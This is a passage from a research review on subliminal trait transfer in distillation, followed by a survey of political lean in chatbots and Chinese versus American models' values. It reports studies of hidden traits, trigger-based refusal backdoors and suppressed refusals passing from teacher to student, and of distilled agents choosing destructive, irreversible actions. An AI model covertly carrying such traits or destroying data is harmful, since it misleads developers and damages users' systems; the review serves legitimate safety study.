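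If a student's number output instead depends on −*a* + 2*b*, the same imitation step lowers *a* by 0.01, so the student likes owls a little less. When the student has a different starting point, its matrix *K* replaces one of the *J*s, and the product Δᵀ*K*ᵀ*J*Δ can have either sign. Real students from another model family also start with outputs that differ from the teacher's for many reasons unrelated to owls, and much of their training goes into reducing those differences.

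The calculation covers one small step and doesn't give the size of the shift. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas the owl teacher only had a different prompt.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) fills that last gap. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues found that a prompt about loving an animal acts on the teacher much as a steering vector would, and that training a student on the numbers the teacher then writes installs a similar vector in the student. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a weight that is always switched on, so the calculation above applies approximately to prompted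 teachers too.

The account also predicts which traits will pass on. Researchers added a vector for each of 16 animals directly to Qwen2.5. The more a vector changed the model's stated favourite, the more the trait tended to pass to students. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, neither the vector nor the training had any effect.

### How well it replicates

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment on three open models, always with a student from the same model as its teacher. The effect was clear in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral-8B. They also tried actors and politicians. Preferences for politicians passed on more strongly than preferences for animals, which is relevant to political leanings. In the most dramatic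 case, Qwen named Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies after training on a Trump-prompted teacher's numbers, against 0.06% for the control student.

However, the training also made some of these students worse at answering questions. After the animal training, only about half of Qwen's replies were straightforward answers, down from 99%. For elephants, dogs and tigers, Qwen named the animal less often after training on numbers from a teacher that was meant to favor it, the opposite of the expected effect.

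A simple classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's numbers from the control numbers, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5. So a developer who inspected the training data for a hidden preference would probably have found nothing.

### Different models, different results

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether the effect can cross from one model to another.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested every pairing of Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models. To favor transfer, they selected from 40,000 number sequences the 10,000 most closely linked to the trait according to the student's own probabilities. Qwen students of a malicious Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time, while no student with a teacher from another family exceeded 0.83%. The Qwen result somewhat overstates same-model transfer, because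 the rate for Llama students of a Llama teacher was only 0.84%. But owl preferences showed the same contrast, with 7% to 29% within a model and about 1% to 2% across models.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reached the opposite headline: transfer does not require shared weights, training data or architecture. They used small base models called Pythia, because researchers have trained versions that differ only in their random starting weights or the order of their data, and they added OLMo models for comparison. The main results for number sequences were:

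| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The rise is in the probability that a student names the teacher's animal. In the fourth row, 5,010 students beat every control. Chance would rarely produce more than 586, so the effect is real, but it is tiny. The medians include only students that beat the controls, so the typical effect is even smaller. Some of the strongest transfer between Pythia models came after such long training that the students had become worse at language.

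These two sets of results are fairly consistent. The calculation shows that a shared starting point is enough to move a student toward its teacher, but not that it is necessary. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students, so they could detect a rise of a point or two. Liu and colleagues could easily have missed a rise that small, and a couple of their cross-model owl figures are compatible with one. In both studies, far more passes on when teacher and student share a model.

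In the *Imprinting* experiment, where 15 to 28 points passed from Qwen3 to other models, the kind of data probably mattered more than the starting weights. Blank and colleagues distinguish two kinds of effect that a steering vector has on a model's writing. Some are meaningful and look similar in any model, such as more cautious wording. Others are quirks of the particular model, such as slightly different odds for certain numbers. A list of numbers contains only the quirks, which another model can learn little from, while an explanation in English contains both. For example, Ministral-8B learned almost nothing from its own family's number lists, but copies of it trained on ordinary worked answers from the two Qwen3 teachers ended up 15.2 points apart.

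Studies still disagree about some of the details of subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues concluded that it needs an adaptive optimiser, a training procedure that scales each weight's steps separately. Tang and colleagues produced it without one by using a much higher learning rate. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier experiments on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. The details of the mechanism therefore seem to vary from model to model, and results from very small models may not apply to commercial ones.

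A second way to distil a model works more easily between different models. The student writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed on in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The student is trained on the teacher's probability for "bear" throughout, even if the word never appears in the text, which helps explain the result. When the researchers removed animal names from the comparison, almost nothing passed from one size of Pythia to a larger one. Tang and Yen also tried training from probabilities, and their opposed teachers produced gaps of 7.4 and 9.1 points, much smaller than the gaps from written answers. Written answers are the more relevant case because a company that buys a rival's answers usually gets the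 text and few or none of the probabilities.

### Refusals

A preference for owls can affect everything a model writes, at least slightly. But a model refuses only when it gets an inappropriate request, and maths problems give a teacher model no reason to refuse.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse any prompt containing a secret trigger, which the teachers did 99% to 100% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' ordinary text refused triggered prompts about 1% of the time, hardly more than before training. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities for ordinary prompts refused triggered prompts up to 85.5% of the time. In that experiment, the trigger was a combination of common words such as "name" and "many". Any one of these words in an ordinary prompt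 may have slightly raised the teacher's chance of refusing, which would show in its probabilities but almost never in a sampled answer.

The same study found that exam knowledge passes on more readily. Teachers trained on a set of difficult science questions raised their students' scores on those questions by 3.2 points on average, even when the students trained on lists of numbers. This part of the evidence is weaker because, for one student, numbers from a control teacher with no exam training raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 3.5 for the trained teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198. The difference was much larger on a second exam, where the trained teacher raised the student's score by 6.3 points and the control lowered it by 2.6.

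A secret trigger is a poor model of ordinary refusals, because any modern student can already tell a request for a bomb from a request for a recipe. The student does not have to learn when to refuse, only how readily. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured that directly. They suppressed refusal in two teachers by subtracting a steering vector, had them answer harmless questions, and trained copies of the same models on the answers. Their transfer ratio is

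*τ* = (rise in the student's unsafe answers) / (rise in the teacher's unsafe answers)

with each rise measured against an unaltered version. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4. Its student gave 60, against 6 for a control student, so *τ* = 54/88, or 0.61. Llama 2 was more resistant. Its student was almost unaffected while the teacher complied with up to 45% of harmful requests, and *τ* reached 0.25 to 0.32 only when the teacher complied with nearly all of them. These figures come from one student per setting and from teachers and students that shared a model, so they are probably close to an upper limit for copying between companies.

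### Dangerous habits in agents

Companies also distil agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a Llama teacher to delete things, then had it write plans for safe tasks such as generating reports. They threw out every plan that mentioned deleting, removing or anything similar. On ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, students of this teacher chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model.

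The teacher's habit accounts for only part of that increase. The rate also reached 6.9% for a student whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, and 16.4% for one whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks. Training had made these students commit to an action immediately, and sometimes that action was destructive. The effect persisted in a more realistic test, where agents could look around first and the software executed their commands. The biased student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the student whose teacher had learned reversible actions and 6.4% for the original model.

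The results varied widely between training runs that should have been equivalent. The 35.5% is an average of three students' scores: 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. When a second filter removed a single plan from the training data, the 8.8% rose to 27.8%. With a Llama teacher and a Qwen student, the average was 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, but one of the three students scored below the original. A developer who trained one student from this teacher could find a serious problem or none, and either result would be weak evidence about the next student.

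Dang and colleagues also built a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students did not learn this behavior. This is weak evidence because the teacher itself had learned the behavior imperfectly, but it agrees with the result for triggered refusals.

Their filter may partly explain why the habit passed on. It removed between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans and almost none of the control teachers', so the student could have learned something from the mix of tasks that remained. With larger models, the filter kept most of the plans and the habit still passed on, so this can't be the whole explanation.

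### Taking one habit and leaving another

A developer who has full access to the teacher can be much more selective about what the student copies. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) used a teacher with an added refusal vector, which made it refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones. They didn't want the student to copy all of this behavior, so they trained it on only 100 harmful prompts and compared its probabilities with the teacher's on only the 50 tokens most characteristic of refusals.

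Qwen2.5-7B went from giving harmful answers to 4.6% of harmful prompts to 1.5%, while its average score on general tests stayed at about 69%. Two Llama models improved less. A student that had inherited the teacher's habit of refusing everything would have failed the general tests, so that habit was not passed on. But maths and coding tests are a poor check for milder over-refusal, because they contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process.

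Li and colleagues separated two traits that the teacher always showed together, which in the genetic model corresponds to very frequent recombination. But they owned the teacher, could read its probabilities, and knew in advance which trait they didn't want to pass on. A company training on a rival's text has none of these advantages and may not know that the unwanted value is there.

### How tightly are values tied to skills?

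Most of these experiments use teachers with exaggerated traits, which makes a shift easier to detect. *Imprinting* also covers the ordinary case of an unmodified teacher. Tang and Yen trained students on answers from the original Qwen3 and Mistral Small, which avoided harm in 50.6% and 36.8% of scenarios.

| Student | Harm avoidance before training | After training on Qwen3 (50.6%) | After training on Mistral Small (36.8%) |
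|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 26.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.1% | 11.3% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 31.0% |

All three students moved a good part of the way towards Qwen3. When Mistral Small was the teacher, only Granite moved towards it. Qwen2.5 moved away, and Ministral's small drop could be chance. So we can't assume that a student will end up closer to an ordinary teacher's values, even when it learns the teacher's skills. Some of the movement towards Qwen3 may have come from better reasoning, which could help a student notice the risk in a scenario.

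Further post-training weakens a teacher's influence on its student's values but doesn't necessarily remove it. Tang and Yen trained students of the original Qwen3 and of the harm-accepting version to prefer safer answers, and both groups became more harm-avoiding. The difference between the two Granite students fell from 16.6 points to 7.0, but the difference between the Qwen2.5 students fell only from 14.6 to 12.8. Commercial developers do far more post-training than this, and if the American accusations are right, some also mix answers from several rivals, which should dilute any one teacher's influence.

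If two possible teachers differ by 10 points on some value, the six *Imprinting* pairs suggest that a developer's choice between them could change the student's score by anywhere from almost nothing to about 9 points, before any later training. Values and skills therefore don't always transfer together, and a developer can copy one without the other, often by accident. But values that do transfer along with skills could account for a noticeable part of a shared lean. The outcome in a particular case depends on the teacher, the student and the value.

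## Why do models from different developers lean the same way politically?

On most political tests, most chatbots come out left of centre. *The Hidden Bias* (Löhr, Yuan and Färber, 2025) tested eight models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, and all eight leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models' answers with German parties' positions, and every model was closer to the left-wing parties than to the right-wing ones. In a Stanford survey of more than 10,000 Americans, cited in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), respondents also saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all of the 24 models.

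### What the tests measure

Many of these studies use the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. It has 62 statements, such as one about whether globalisation should serve humanity or corporations. Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option.

*Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is little documentation of how the quiz was developed, and that some of its statements are loaded or irrelevant (one is about astrology). Wording can also reverse a model's apparent politics. GPT-3.5 agreed with a quiz statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which is scored as a right-wing answer, but it also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which is scored as a left-wing one.

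Faulborn and colleagues used statements from both sources, phrased each request in 30 ways, and mostly let the models answer in their own words. Their score is

lean = ((*A*ᵣ − *D*ᵣ) − (*A*ₗ − *D*ₗ)) / 2

where *A*ₗ and *D*ₗ are the shares of left-wing statements that a model agrees and disagrees with, and *A*ᵣ and *D*ᵣ are the same for right-wing statements. The result runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 60%, scores −0.4. A model that agrees with absolutely everything scores zero, the same as a perfectly balanced one. On this measure the quiz exaggerated the lean of some models, GPT-3.5 in particular, but the tuned models still came out on the left overall.

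*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) makes a more basic objection. A model that has to agree or disagree can't respond that both sides have good arguments, so its answer may show only which side it picks when forced to choose. Tam gave the assistant version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B a set of 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and it responded with neutral, balanced summaries.

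But the lean also appears in tests without forced choices. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write a short essay on each quiz statement and had GPT-3.5 rate the essays. Most models still came out left and liberal. The test format matters much more for some models than for others. Löhr and colleagues, who allowed only "agree" or "disagree", scored DeepSeek-R1 at −0.917 on economics, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the essay test, a model with the same label scored −1.4 on a scale from −10 to 10, close to the centre. Llama 4 was far to the left in both tests.

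Using AI models to judge the answers can also distort the results. Khetan and Khetan put eight models through 20 role-played dilemmas, and three AI judges scored the responses from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39, but the judges gave a deliberately balanced response a score of 15.5. If 15.5 is the true centre, the seven models lean left by about 9 to 23 points, and a good part of their apparent lean comes from the judges. This correction is rough because it depends on a single balanced response.

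### Left-leaning text in the training data

The simplest explanation is that the models learn from a shared source of text. If more of that text leans left than right, the models might lean left without any copying or pressure to do so.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, checked this for three families of open models. They took large random samples of the training data and had two language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, the left-leaning ones were more common in every dataset:

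| Training data | Used for | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of pretraining | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 2.55 |
| Example answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 6.28 |
| Pairs of better and worse answers | OLMo 3, post-training | 4.46 |

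The labellers were language models, so they might have had a political lean. But on news articles that people had labelled, they missed more of the left-leaning articles than the right-leaning ones, so they may have understated the imbalance. A count of news sites with a known slant, which didn't use the labellers, found an imbalance in the same direction in all three pretraining datasets it covered.

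Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. For each issue, they calculated the stance of a dataset as

(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

where *S* is the number of documents that support a policy and *O* the number that oppose it. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each. The correlation between a model's eight stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. For Pythia it was only 0.66, which could be chance, and Pythia gave many unusable answers.

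The three families' training data did not overlap, so the models cannot lean the same way only because their developers downloaded the same files. But all three datasets still draw heavily on the public web, much of it through Common Crawl. Yax and colleagues found that this shared source made Pythia and an earlier Falcon look related in the family tree they built. Different samples from the same web would probably have similar politics.

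The stances of the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. This makes the 0.88 correlation less impressive, because a model that matches its own dataset will match the others nearly as well. A model could get its stances from another source, such as raters who hold common opinions about welfare and the environment, and still correlate strongly with the data. To show that the data caused the stances, researchers would need to train two models on text with different politics. Ceron and colleagues say clearly that they did not show causation.

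The Pile dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so its imbalance can't have come from chatbot text on the web. If that imbalance is enough to make a model lean left, copying isn't needed to explain the lean. Pythia, the model trained on the Pile, doesn't settle the question, because it had no statistically clear stance on four of the eight issues and slightly favoured restricting migration.

### Before and after post-training

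Pretraining data doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because some base models don't lean left. Faulborn and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama, Falcon and Mistral all scored around zero, while the post-trained versions were clearly further left in all three families. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) summarises an older study by Santurkar and others as finding base models somewhat conservative. However, Ceron and colleagues found that the base version of OLMo 3 took the same sides as the post-trained versions, only more weakly.

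Most of this conflict comes from how the stances are measured, because a correlation ignores their strength. Suppose the training data has stances of 0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 on three issues, and a base model has 0.06, 0.04 and −0.02. The two correlate perfectly, but the base model would look almost neutral on the kind of score Faulborn and colleagues use. If post-training multiplied those weak stances by ten, the model would seem to move sharply left, even though its pattern of stances had not changed.

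A score near zero can also come from strong answers that contradict each other. One small Llama base model looked moderately left-wing when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right-wing when the prompt said "please respond". In Tam's examples, the base version of Llama 3.1 continued the sentence about abortion by calling access "a right, not a privilege", and continued "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster. A base model is trained on text by partisans of both sides and imitates whichever side the prompt suggests. Post-training gives it a single persona, so its answers stop cancelling out.

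That voice could have been neutral, so we still need to explain why it tends to lean left when a model has to choose. Post-training data is one possible cause. OLMo 3's example answers contained less politics than its pretraining text, but their political content leaned left by more than six to one. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found a similar pattern for bias in general in the same model family. Pretraining set most of what the paper calls deep bias, and each later stage added more shallow bias.

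An economics test gives a cleaner comparison, because the questions have right answers. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict the direction of effects reported in leading economics journals, such as whether a minimum wage rise reduced hiring. They concentrated on 878 findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, and one side was right. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the interventionists were right. The average accuracy gap was 8.5 percentage points for commercial models and 14.2 for open ones.

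That gap is partly an artefact, because the interventionists were right in 57.7% of the cases. A model that sided with them at random 57.7% of the time would be correct in 57.7% of the cases where they were right and 42.3% of the cases where they weren't, a gap of 15 points with no political bias.

Lee and colleagues' other measure doesn't have this problem:

skew = 100 × (interventionist errors − free-market errors) / all errors

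The guesser would make about 214 errors in each direction, so its skew would be zero. The commercial models had a skew of 2.3 and the open models had a skew of 7.3, which is a fairly mild lean.

Two Qwen base models showed a bias on one measure but almost none on the other. Their accuracy gaps were already about 10 and 12 points, so Lee and colleagues suggest that the bias starts in pretraining. But their skew was close to zero, at +1.9 and −2.0, and rose to +16.9 and +9.6 after tuning. On skew, which is the better measure, the lean therefore appeared during post-training, as it did in Faulborn and colleagues' results. The role-play test is an exception, because Khetan and Khetan's scores were nearly the same for a Qwen base model (25.7) and its tuned version (26.1).

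### Larger models and other languages

Exler and colleagues used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice quiz, to place models on a scale where 0% is the centre. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights were 9% to the left, those with 32 billion were 14%, and larger models were 22%. Gurgurov and colleagues also found that larger models were further left in all three families they tested, but Faulborn and colleagues found that size had little effect.

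Faulborn and colleagues compared Llama models with 7 and 13 billion weights, a narrower range than the 8 and 70 billion in the other studies. Noise probably also accounts for some of the trend. If a small model answers partly at random, its average moves towards the middle of the scale, so a larger, more consistent model with the same underlying lean will look more extreme. Consistent with this, Gurgurov and colleagues found that the larger models' results varied less from language to language. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that political views themselves change with size.

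Language makes a larger difference for some models. Gurgurov and colleagues gave seven models the Political Compass quiz in 14 languages. In the larger models, English answers were among the furthest left, while Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers were often closer to the centre or to the right of it. Löhr and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini moved right on economics, from −0.83 to about −0.33, when they asked in Czech. Exler and colleagues found a much weaker effect for German, with models averaging 13.5% to the left in German and 15.0% in English. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), which used mostly geopolitical questions, found that changing the language shifted stances more than any other prompt change it tested.

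The difference between languages counts in favour of a shared source. Each comparison involves the same developer, weights and company guidelines, so none of these can explain the difference alone. Political differences between the texts written in each language could explain it. But post-training data is also mostly in English, so a lean acquired from raters or example answers might be weaker in Czech. Testing base models in the same 14 languages would help distinguish these explanations.

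### Does training for harmlessness and honesty favour the left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that training models to be harmless and honest inevitably makes them lean left. Being harmless in practice means avoiding hate speech, harassment and discrimination, which are particular concerns of the left. Being honest usually means agreeing with scientific consensus, and rejection of that consensus on climate change and vaccines is more common on the far right. Conservatives give more weight than liberals to values such as authority, loyalty and sanctity, but developers don't train models to respect these. He concludes that people who complain about the lean are really complaining about safety training.

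Some evidence supports him. He cites a 2024 study by Fulay and others in which training models for truthfulness increased their left-leaning bias. In Khetan and Khetan's role-plays, models scored 17.0 out of 20 for egalitarianism but only 7.1 for tradition and 6.1 for deference to authority.

His conclusion is too strong. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be harmless and honest, and Faulborn and colleagues placed it fairly close to the centre. In the essay test, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o all scored within 0.7 points of the centre on economics, on a scale from −10 to 10, though the last two were somewhat liberal on social questions. So a developer can train a useful assistant that leans left very little, at least on economics.

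People also disagree politically about what counts as harm. Both sides of the abortion debate, for instance, think the other side's position causes terrible harm. A rule to avoid harm doesn't settle which side a model should take, so the people who write the guidelines and rate the answers have to decide. Many questions on these tests also have little to do with either harmlessness or scientific consensus. For example, it is hard to see why avoiding hate speech would make a model favour higher taxes.

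Lee and colleagues found that the mistakes of 15 of the 20 models leaned towards intervention, though only slightly on average. This is some evidence against the idea that models lean left only because they report the facts honestly, since their mistakes would then fall equally on both sides.

A weaker version of Hagendorff's argument is plausible. Raters who reward tact and concern for vulnerable people may also be rewarding answers that happen to sound progressive. Soubki and colleagues showed that a trait can increase this way without itself being rewarded. In Sober's terms, there would be selection *for* harmlessness and only selection *of* the political lean. Models from separate companies would then end up with similar politics without copying and without anyone wanting it. Researchers could test this by training one base model on harmlessness examples with no political content and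 checking whether its political answers move left.

### Developers who pushed the other way

Several developers have said they want to change their models' political lean, which they would have no reason to do if customers wanted left-leaning models. Hagendorff quotes Meta's announcement of Llama 4, in which the company said that leading models have historically leaned left and that its goal is "to remove bias from our AI models". He also cites xAI's promotion of Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. In late 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements of political bias in their own models, and both said they wanted even-handed answers. A US executive order of July 2025 also told federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral, so at least one large customer now discourages the lean. Most of the models in these studies are too old for the order to have affected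 them.

Meta's efforts seem to have changed what Llama will say more than what it says by default. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi asked models to write as people with extreme views of different kinds, and measured how much of the political map the resulting essays covered:

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default economic position (−10 is far left) | −2.0 | −4.6 | −6.4 |
| Default social position (−10 is most liberal) | −1.2 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
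| Share of the political map covered | 1.7% | 14.8% | 50.6% |

Llama 4 will produce arguments for a far wider range of positions than its predecessors, which is close to Meta's other stated aim of articulating both sides. But its default economic position moved further left. This comparison isn't quite fair to Meta, because the Llama 2 model was small and the later two were much larger. When Löhr and colleagues compared Llama 4 with its immediate predecessor, Llama 3.3, the two had identical scores on economics, and Llama 4 was less liberal on social questions (−0.61 versus −0.81).

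Grok is the only model of the eight in *PoliticsBench* that didn't lean left. It averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The balanced response scored 15.5, which puts Grok about 23 points to its right, roughly as far as Llama was to its left. That would be a clear difference from the other models, but without an older Grok for comparison we can't tell whether xAI moved it there.

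All three versions of Grok that Lee and colleagues tested were more accurate when the pro-intervention side was right than when the free-market side was. The gap was 16.7 points for Grok 3-mini, 9.1 for Grok 3 and 1.6 for Grok 4.1 Fast. But the gap also fell from 9.8 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to −0.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate when the free-market side was right. Newer models generally have smaller gaps, perhaps because they know more economics and guess less, so we can't credit xAI's campaign for Grok's improvement.

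Changing a model's politics also isn't technically difficult. Gurgurov and colleagues summarise work by David Rozado in which a limited amount of politically slanted training data was enough, and they shifted models' answers in several languages by adjusting the models' internal activity. So if a company says it wants to remove a lean and the lean persists, either the company hasn't tried very hard or something else in the model's training keeps restoring it. Raters who reward progressive-sounding answers would have that effect even if the company's executives and some of its customers wanted the opposite.

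That the lean has persisted is therefore evidence, though not very strong evidence, that the market doesn't select for left-wing politics. The Stanford survey found that people notice a slant, but they won't necessarily cancel their subscriptions over it, and some may even like it. None of these studies measures whether a model's politics affect its sales.

### Has the lean been copied?

No published study seems to compare distilled and undistilled models on political questions while keeping everything else the same. The general evidence on distillation doesn't make up for this. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) notes that a student can differ substantially from its teacher even when it performs well, and that distillation can change social biases in ways that ordinary test scores don't reveal. In van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment, students picked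 up a preference for a politician from a teacher's lists of numbers, but only when student and teacher were built on the same model.

The closest experiment is in *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances on topics such as immigration throughout post-training. Most of the change happened early, while the models were learning from example answers. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of conversations with GPT-3.5, became more neutral, and 72.3% of the sampled WildChat answers on these topics were neutral. Models trained on the Alpaca dataset became more supportive of the positions they were asked about, and 67% of Alpaca's answers were supportive.

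So a student picks up political stances from a teacher's answers when those answers discuss politics. But OpenAI models also wrote the answers in Alpaca, and the two datasets still produced different stances, so the choice of questions and the version of the teacher can matter as much as which company made it. The experiment also doesn't show that a student can pick up political stances from maths or programming answers, which hitchhiking would require.

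A few published scores allow a rough check of whether training on another model's answers also passes on that model's politics. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's list includes OpenThinker, which other researchers made by training a Qwen model on R1's answers. In the essay test, OpenThinker scored −4.6 on economics and −3.4 on social questions. The model labelled R1 scored −1.4 and 1.2, and an older Qwen model of OpenThinker's size scored −3.2 and −1.7. OpenThinker was much closer to the older Qwen model than to R1, which suggests that its politics didn't come from R1. This is only one case, and OpenThinker wasn't built from that older Qwen model.

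Exler and colleagues found that DeepSeek's R1 and an American model called s1 differed by only 1.8 percentage points, and concluded that a model's country of origin probably doesn't matter. But this is weak evidence, because both models started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. The R1 in their study has 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as the full R1, so it must be the version DeepSeek made by training that Qwen model on R1's answers.

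Copying may still help preserve the lean. OLMo 3's example answers were its most left-leaning data, and its predecessor, OLMo 2, learned partly from GPT-4o's responses. If models also wrote many of OLMo 3's example answers, some of that six-to-one imbalance came from earlier chatbots. The same would apply to any developer who uses a rival's answers instead of paying human writers.

This is hard to detect while nearly all the available teachers lean left, because a student will end up on the left whichever teacher its developer chooses. A teacher with different politics would be much more informative. Grok may be one, and the American security agencies list it among the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot used. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on maths answers from Grok and another on maths answers from Llama, which was at the opposite end from Grok in *PoliticsBench*, then ask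 both students about politics.

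## Do Chinese models hold different values from American ones?

Comparing Chinese and American models is close to a natural experiment, because their developers face different pressures that no researcher imposed. The Chinese government gives developers written rules on which political content their models must avoid. It also began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, so Chinese developers compete in a partly separate market. But they train on much of the same web text as American developers, and according to the American security agencies, some have also trained on answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini. If pressure shapes values, Chinese and American models should differ wherever the pressures on them differ. If the values come from copying or shared text, the models should be alike even there.

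Comparing Chinese and American models isn't a clean experiment, because their developers also differ in funding, computing power and the amount of Chinese text they use. Similar values also don't help us tell copying from convergence where developers face the same pressures. For example, developers in both countries want a polite assistant, so convergent selection predicts polite models in both.

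### What the Chinese rules demand

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes China's rules for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Before releasing a service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In 2024, 238 services did so. The regulator also audits how models answer politically sensitive questions, and in 2025 it ran a campaign that made companies tighten their filters.

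In Sober's terms this looks like selection *for* a trait, since a model that fails the assessment can't legally launch. But the rules are much more specific about what models must not say than about what they should value. The official list of core socialist values includes freedom, equality and friendliness as well as patriotism, and an assistant modelled on ChatGPT would already satisfy much of that list. So the rules might change what a Chinese model refuses to discuss more than how it judges everyday conduct.

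### Chinese models, American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. The first, the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. One, for example, is about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The second used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are justifiable. Each model answered 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, with no stated nationality, as a Chinese citizen and as an American one.

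The researchers compared each model's average answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people on the moral questionnaire, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people on the survey. Because some people give high ratings to everything, the researchers first rescaled each person's and each model's ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model's ratings and each person's, which equals their correlation after this rescaling.

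All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The average gap in similarity was about 0.18 on the moral questionnaire and 0.30 on the survey. The developer's country made no detectable difference on the moral questionnaire. On the survey, the gap was about 0.29 for Chinese models and 0.32 for American ones. (The survey comparison covers only 15 models, because the other five refused some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.)

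Part of the gap on the moral questionnaire may come from the human answers rather than the models. The average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's, perhaps because the Chinese respondents varied more. But Haslett and colleagues found that every model leaned further towards the Americans than the average Chinese answer did.

The care statements account for about a third of the gap on that questionnaire. Models and Americans rated them highest, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. On the survey, models and Americans were more accepting than Chinese respondents of homosexuality and casual sex, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming benefits one isn't entitled to. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, which is hard to explain by demand from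 Chinese users.

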